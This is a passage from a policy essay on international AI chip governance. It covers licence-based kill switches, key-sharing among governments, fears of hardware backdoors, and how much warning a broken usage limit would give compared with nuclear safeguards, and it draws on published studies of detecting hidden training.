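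Other evidence supports Foster. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a May 2026 commentary for the Heritage Foundation, Dorsey writes that developers have already demonstrated signal-delay checks on H100s. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying chips' location and identity. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips.

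Nvidia's requirement is still quite limited. According to Voltgrid News, the company gave no start date and did not explain what would happen to customers who refused. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so older ones such as the H100 would need another method.

Foster also told the magazine that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips. The system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. If Congress took up the bill, it would have to decide who could grant or withhold licences.

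### Who could switch the chips off?

An international authority could give one official the key for signing operating licences, or divide that power among several governments. If each of *n* governments holds one key and a licence needs *k* signatures, the chips stop only when at least *n* − *k* + 1 governments refuse to sign, and a thief must steal *k* keys to forge a licence and keep the chips running.

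| Signatures needed for a licence | Governments that must refuse to stop the chips | Keys a thief must steal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

Requiring every signature gives the best protection against theft, but then one government's refusal or one lost key can shut down everybody's chips. Requiring three signatures out of five looks like a reasonable compromise for an authority with many members. But a country that holds one key and has two allies among the other key-holders could keep its licences however badly it behaved.

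Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China, works like the two-of-two rule. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, chips in registered data centres would eventually run cryptographic software that lets either government halt them at any time. Neither government would have to trust the other to stop, because each could halt the other's chips as well as its own. If the technology is not ready in time, the plan allows for cruder kill switches, or chips that are easy to stop in some other way.

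Baruch opposed the veto because it would let one government block a punishment, whereas Plan A would let one government impose the punishment alone. That should deter cheating, but it would also let either side shut down the world's AI over an unrelated dispute, such as one about Taiwan. The country that depended less on AI at the time would lose less by doing so.

Plan A offers other countries a share of computing power in return for joining, but in Astral Codex Ten's account only the United States and China can halt the chips. The plan borrows some features of a lease without changing who owns the chips. It would require buyers to register, accept inspections and get permission before reselling.

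*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that relies more on human inspectors than on keys. A council led by the United States and China would govern the treaty, and other powerful states could join it. Any group of chips larger than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The treaty would later introduce tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to allow more uses with fewer intrusive inspections.

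The treaty's limits are also much lower than those in the hypothetical example. It would prohibit training runs above about 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which the treaty would have prohibited.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also raise the possibility of hardware that automatically shuts down a large cluster when it exceeds a set threshold. No government could then use the shutdown to settle an unrelated dispute, but whoever set the threshold would still have considerable power.

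### Fear of hidden access

A country that leased its chips would worry that the supplier kept powers the lease did not mention. China has already raised a similar worry with Nvidia, which its internet regulator summoned on 31 July 2025 to explain possible "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in the weakened H20 chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. The Chip Security Act, a proposal to locate chips, was then two months old and had already made a foreign customer suspicious of chips it could legally buy.

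Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls while officials kept a copy of the keys. A researcher found a way around the government's access in 1994, and the project ended within a few years.

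Reber's argument is strong against a secret command that stops every chip, because anyone who learned the command could use it. It is weaker against operating licences, because a thief with the signing keys could keep chips running but could not stop them while the real authority went on issuing licences. But an attacker could stop the chips by keeping the authority offline for long enough, so the hospitals would depend on the authority's computers staying online as well as on its willingness to issue licences.

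### What openness and samples could settle

Publishing the design would let a lessee's engineers look for hidden commands and reporting channels, as Petrie and colleagues propose for their guarantee processor. The lessee could also take apart a random sample of delivered chips to check that the factory had followed the design, as auditors would under the same proposal.

A lessee looking for a hidden off-switch needs to examine fewer chips than an inspector looking for secret tampering, because the switch is of little use unless most of the chips have it. If half of them had it, a random sample of five would have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one that did. At $40,000 each, the five chips would cost $200,000. Recognising the switch is still the hard part, and a lessee with few chip engineers would have to rely on someone else's engineers.

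Taking chips apart would also teach the lessee how the usage limit works. The authority could accept this if the limit depended on secret keys rather than a secret design. It would have to cancel the keys of every chip it gave up for testing.

Location checks may also make a lessee suspect that the chip is leaking secrets, because they require it to send messages out of the country. The lessee could pass all traffic through its own gateway and let out only the short signed replies. But some common signature methods use a random number each time, and a dishonest manufacturer could replace it with about 32 bytes of hidden data, enough to leak a secret encryption key in one reply. Designers could prevent this by choosing a method that allows only one valid signature for each challenge.

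### Open coercion

Publishing the chips' design does not protect customers from the authority's known power to refuse a licence. The authority might refuse one because of how a country had voted at the United Nations, and the chips would still be working exactly as published. Nuclear customers have had the same worry. In 2007 Russia delayed the first fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor. Its contractor blamed late payments by Iran, but many observers thought Moscow was applying pressure over Iran's enrichment programme.

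A reactor usually runs for a year or more before it needs new fuel, so its owner has time to negotiate or look for another supplier. A chip with a weekly licence would stop within days if the licence were not renewed, so lessees would reasonably ask for a reserve of licences that the authority could not cancel.

The size of that reserve would be hard to agree on. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips with 90 days of licences could do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly a third of the forbidden training run, after the authority had refused to renew the licences. A 30-day reserve would reduce that to about 10^25 FLOP, but hospitals whose licences were not renewed would have only a month to find other computers.

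## How much warning would a broken limit give?

A usage limit that eventually fails can still be worth having if other countries learn of the breach early enough to respond. Arms-control specialists call this timely warning. The 1978 US law that cut off fuel for India's Tarapur power station also made timely warning a legal test. Before officials let a country extract plutonium from US-supplied fuel, they must consider above all whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before that country could make a bomb.

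Detection can come too late to count as warning. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that the worldwide sensor network for nuclear tests detected all six of North Korea's known tests. But each detection came after North Korea had already built the bomb it tested.

Warning time runs from the detection of a breach to the moment when the forbidden result is ready:

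*warning time = time to defeat the limit + time to produce the forbidden result − delay before anyone notices*

The delay starts when the country begins to break the limit. If the delay is longer than the other two periods together, there is no warning. If someone notices preparations before the breach begins, the delay is negative and the warning is longer.

### Uranium and plutonium

In April 1946 the scientists estimated one to three years for denatured uranium without a separation plant and "some months" with one. The shorter estimate is close to the IAEA's current planning assumption that a country with every plant ready could turn low-enriched uranium into the metal parts of a bomb in 3 to 12 months. For separated plutonium, the IAEA assumes one to three weeks if the plutonium is an oxide or another pure compound, and 7 to 10 days if it is already metal. Plutonium is so much quicker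 because the country can leave the denaturant in and needs no time to defeat the limit.

The IAEA's standard goals are to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of low-enriched uranium within a year, and of fresh separated plutonium within a month. Combined with the estimates above, they give:

| Material | Time from diversion to bomb | Warning if others notice at once | Warning if inspectors notice at the IAEA's deadline |
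|---|---|---|---|
| Denatured uranium, no enrichment plant | 1 to 3 years | 1 to 3 years | 0 to 2 years |
| Denatured uranium, enrichment plant ready | 3 to 12 months | 3 to 12 months | None |
| Separated plutonium | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 to 3 weeks | None |

Inspectors could therefore meet their deadline for plutonium and still report the loss after the country had finished the bomb's parts. They might also miss it altogether. Nuclear safeguards aim for about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025).

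The 1946 board wanted a much wider margin. According to Nuclear Policy 101, the board called an activity safe if occasional inspections would give warning well before anyone could finish a bomb. A small research reactor met this standard easily, because it might need ten years or more to make enough plutonium.

### Ten thousand seized chips

Nobody has publicly measured how long a usage limit would hold up against a government trying to break it, so the figures for chips are only illustrations. Suppose a government has 10,000 usage-limited AI chips for its public services and wants to use them for a forbidden training run of 10^25 FLOP, about three times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, the run would take about four weeks.

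The limit might take the government's engineers a year to defeat, or they might have worked out a method before the seizure. Assume that they can apply a finished method to all the chips at once:

| | Others notice when the breach begins | Others notice when training starts | Others notice two weeks into training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit takes a year to defeat** | 56 weeks' warning | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
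| **Method ready in advance** | 4 weeks' warning | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |

The stronger limit adds a year of warning only if someone notices the attempt at the start. A government could leave most of its chips running in hospitals while its engineers experimented on a few, and the authority might suspect nothing until training began. In that case, the year the engineers spent breaking the limit would provide no warning.

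The warning time therefore depends most on how much work remains to break the limit when others find out. In this example, that can change the warning time by a year, while the other inputs change it by weeks. If the method for breaking the limit is already complete, the number of chips matters most, since 1,000 chips would need 41 weeks for the run and 100,000 would need about three days.

The amount of warning also depends on what is forbidden. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that would ban training above a fixed amount of computation, from 10^24 FLOP in the strictest to 10^27 in the most permissive. With 10,000 chips, it would take about three days to reach the lowest limit and almost eight years to reach the highest.

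In some circumstances, a 30-day reserve of operating licences would last just long enough for the government to finish the run without breaking the usage limits.

Four weeks is also optimistic for the government, because chips fail and engineers have to prepare the data and software. But they could do most of that preparation on other computers before they touched the chips with usage limits.

### Signs of hidden training

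The closest published estimate of how soon anyone would notice a broken limit comes from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). In ordinary large-scale training, chips alternate about once a second between heavy computing and lighter communication, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a power meter outside the operator's control and tracked this rhythm with a method from sonar. They detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases.

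They then tried eight ways of hiding the training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. It hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result. If that held at full scale, the four-week run would take 8 to 15 weeks, so a government that hid its training would give others more time to find it.

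These results are encouraging for a data centre that has a meter and is only supposed to run finished models, but they come from simulated power readings. The meter detects a rhythm in power use that other work can share with training, so such work would set it off, as would permitted training. Kimpson and colleagues accepted a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent over a day. At that rate, meters at 1,000 sites would raise about one false alarm a day, and the authority would have to spend time checking each one.

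Tearing out the meter would alert the authority immediately, so a government that wanted secrecy would move the chips to a site without one. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for such a small building. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. If the owner conceals the site, even 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

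The 10,000 chips in the example are thus about the fewest that satellites can reliably find, and the same amount of computing power is getting harder to detect as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a site with the same computing power would need only about 1 megawatt after five years.

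Intelligence agencies might instead notice preparations to defeat the limits. Aarne and Petrie expect them to look for governments with a motive to do so, and to watch industrial buildings that could become secret data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that secret research would be harder to find, because it needs few chips and leaves fewer physical traces than past weapons programmes did. A small team looking for a flaw in a chip would probably be just as hard to find.

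Insiders could also report a broken limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need no new technology. But its checks are designed for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A whistleblower who hesitated for a month would be too late to stop the run in the example.

### Time to respond

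Four weeks of warning helps only governments that can act within that time. Withholding licences would not stop chips whose limits no longer work, so other governments would have to choose among negotiation, sanctions, sabotage and speeding up their own AI development.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommended that a country give four months' notice before leaving such an agreement, so that the members would have time to stay ahead of an outsider that had bought enough chips and was starting to build a data centre. He chose four months because the fastest large AI data centre had taken that long to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives the exact time for that project, Colossus, as 122 days, and one to two years as more typical. A government that seized chips in a working data centre could skip the construction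 and finish the run of 10^25 FLOP four times in four months.

The time available may also shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two rival countries that pause AI development, one of which is six months behind and may secretly resume. At the start of the pause, the cheat would need 12 months to catch up. Because both countries keep adding chips, it would need only 5.74 months two years later. The agreement stops being worthwhile when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens about 19 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to about 32 months. The inputs are assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible and would affect any pause that allowed countries to keep installing chips.

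Plan A is more optimistic about hidden chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), it estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is consistent with the four-week figure, because gaining a decisive advantage is far harder than completing one training run. If 1.5 per cent of today's roughly 20 million AI chips were hidden, they could together do 10^25 FLOP in about a day.

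The decade could be much too long if AI systems can do AI research themselves. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that a country with such systems might then break out very quickly, even with limited computing power. Other countries might have to insist that it delete the systems, which would be hard to verify.

### Where chips differ from nuclear fuel

Chips have an advantage over denatured uranium because the authority can update their limits and let their licences expire. If a country seized chips and had no way to defeat the limit, they would stop working within a week or so, whereas stolen uranium would last for as long as it took to build an enrichment plant.

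Ageing gives only limited protection against the misuse of AI chips. A chip works for around three years, so a limit that held that long would outlast most of the chips it protected. Plutonium-239, by contrast, takes about 24,000 years to lose half its atoms. But a working chip becomes more useful as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a country that seized 10,000 chips and waited two years could do the original four-week job in one week. The chips would then be more dangerous than when the country seized them, even though they would have fallen behind newer ones.

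Large clusters are also easier to spot than enrichment plants. A centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year may need only a few hundred kilowatts, a small fraction of what 10,000 AI chips draw.

The time needed to remove uranium-238 depends on physics, and outsiders can calculate it from the number and type of centrifuges. But a chip's usage limit that would take a year to defeat could take a day once someone finds a flaw or steals a key. Nothing visible would change, so the authority might still count on a year's warning.

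The results also differ in how easily others can undo them. Inspectors can dismantle a bomb and take away its plutonium, but a trained model is information. A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each would fit on a memory stick and pass through a gigabit connection in under ten minutes. At 5 kilobits a second, the same transfer would take more than three years, according to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*. Strict limits on a data centre's connections could therefore keep a model inside, but a government that had seized the building would control the connections.

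If the authority managed to switch off all 10,000 chips the day after training ended, the government could no longer use them to run the model for millions of users, but it could still run a copy on a single H100 elsewhere. Warning is therefore far more useful before training ends than afterward.

### Limited and few, or limited and supervised

Under the board's 1946 safety rule, denatured material was safe in small amounts and needed supervision in large ones. A chip version needs a definition of "few". A sensible one would be few enough that, even without the limit, the forbidden run would take longer than others need to notice and respond:

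*largest safe number of chips = forbidden FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second for each chip × seconds needed to notice and respond)*

If inspectors visit once a year and governments need four months to respond, a broken limit could go unanswered for 16 months. The largest safe number of chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP is then about 600. It rises to about 1,900 with monthly visits and about 2,400 with constant monitoring.

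Inspection alone could not make 10,000 chips safe by this standard, because the run takes only four weeks. For "limited and supervised" chips to meet it, inspectors would have to notice the first attempt to break the limit, and the limit would then have to withstand open attack for at least three more months. If the holder already had a working method of breaking the limit, even perfect inspection would not give enough warning.

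An agreement could instead limit how fast any one data centre may compute. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that do this, and both also ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP. One allows 10^19 FLOP per second, so a run of that size would take about three years. The other allows 10^20, so it would take less than four months.

Either kind of rule has to deal with countries that pool their chips. Pooled reactor fuel would still be denatured, but one shared flaw could remove the limit from every chip in a country. Fifty hospitals with 600 chips each would then have 30,000 unrestricted chips between them, and they might not have to bring the chips together to use them. Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could spread training over many sites to avoid rules written for large clusters.

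The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* allows groups of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. One such group would need nearly five years to reach the treaty's ban at 10^24 FLOP. A thousand groups working together could reach it in about two days if slow connections didn't delay them, but in practice the delays would be large.

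The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the treaty's drafters work, has also studied this loophole. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods would make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret. However, an operation that is eventually discovered could still finish its training first.

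### Redrawing the line

The largest safe number would fall below 600 over time. If the computation needed for the forbidden ability halved every year, the safe number would be about 300 after one year, 75 after three and 19 after five. The authority would have to take chips back. Smaller allowances would not help, because the safe number has to be low enough even for holders whose chips no longer need licences. Waiting for the end of a three-year lease would be too slow, since by then the safe number would have fallen to an eighth of its original value, and any replacement chips would be faster.

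Finding hidden chips would become harder over the same period. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to be the first part of an agreement to fail as violations require less computation. A hidden site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, would need 41 weeks for the forbidden run today and about ten weeks after two years of the same progress.

Governments have sometimes tightened a technical limit quickly. Under the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can bring forward the deadlines for everyone, and members have used this power several times since 1990. But they had years to replace each chemical, and substitutes were available. By contrast, the American threshold of 20 per cent for weapons-usable uranium has not changed since 1979.

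Finke proposes that an AI agreement run for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would decide when countries could safely relax the limits. Tightening them would be harder, because member countries would lose chips that their hospitals already used. A chip authority could make tightening automatic by writing leases that halved the permitted number of chips each year unless the members voted otherwise. Even that schedule would work only if training methods improved at a steady pace.
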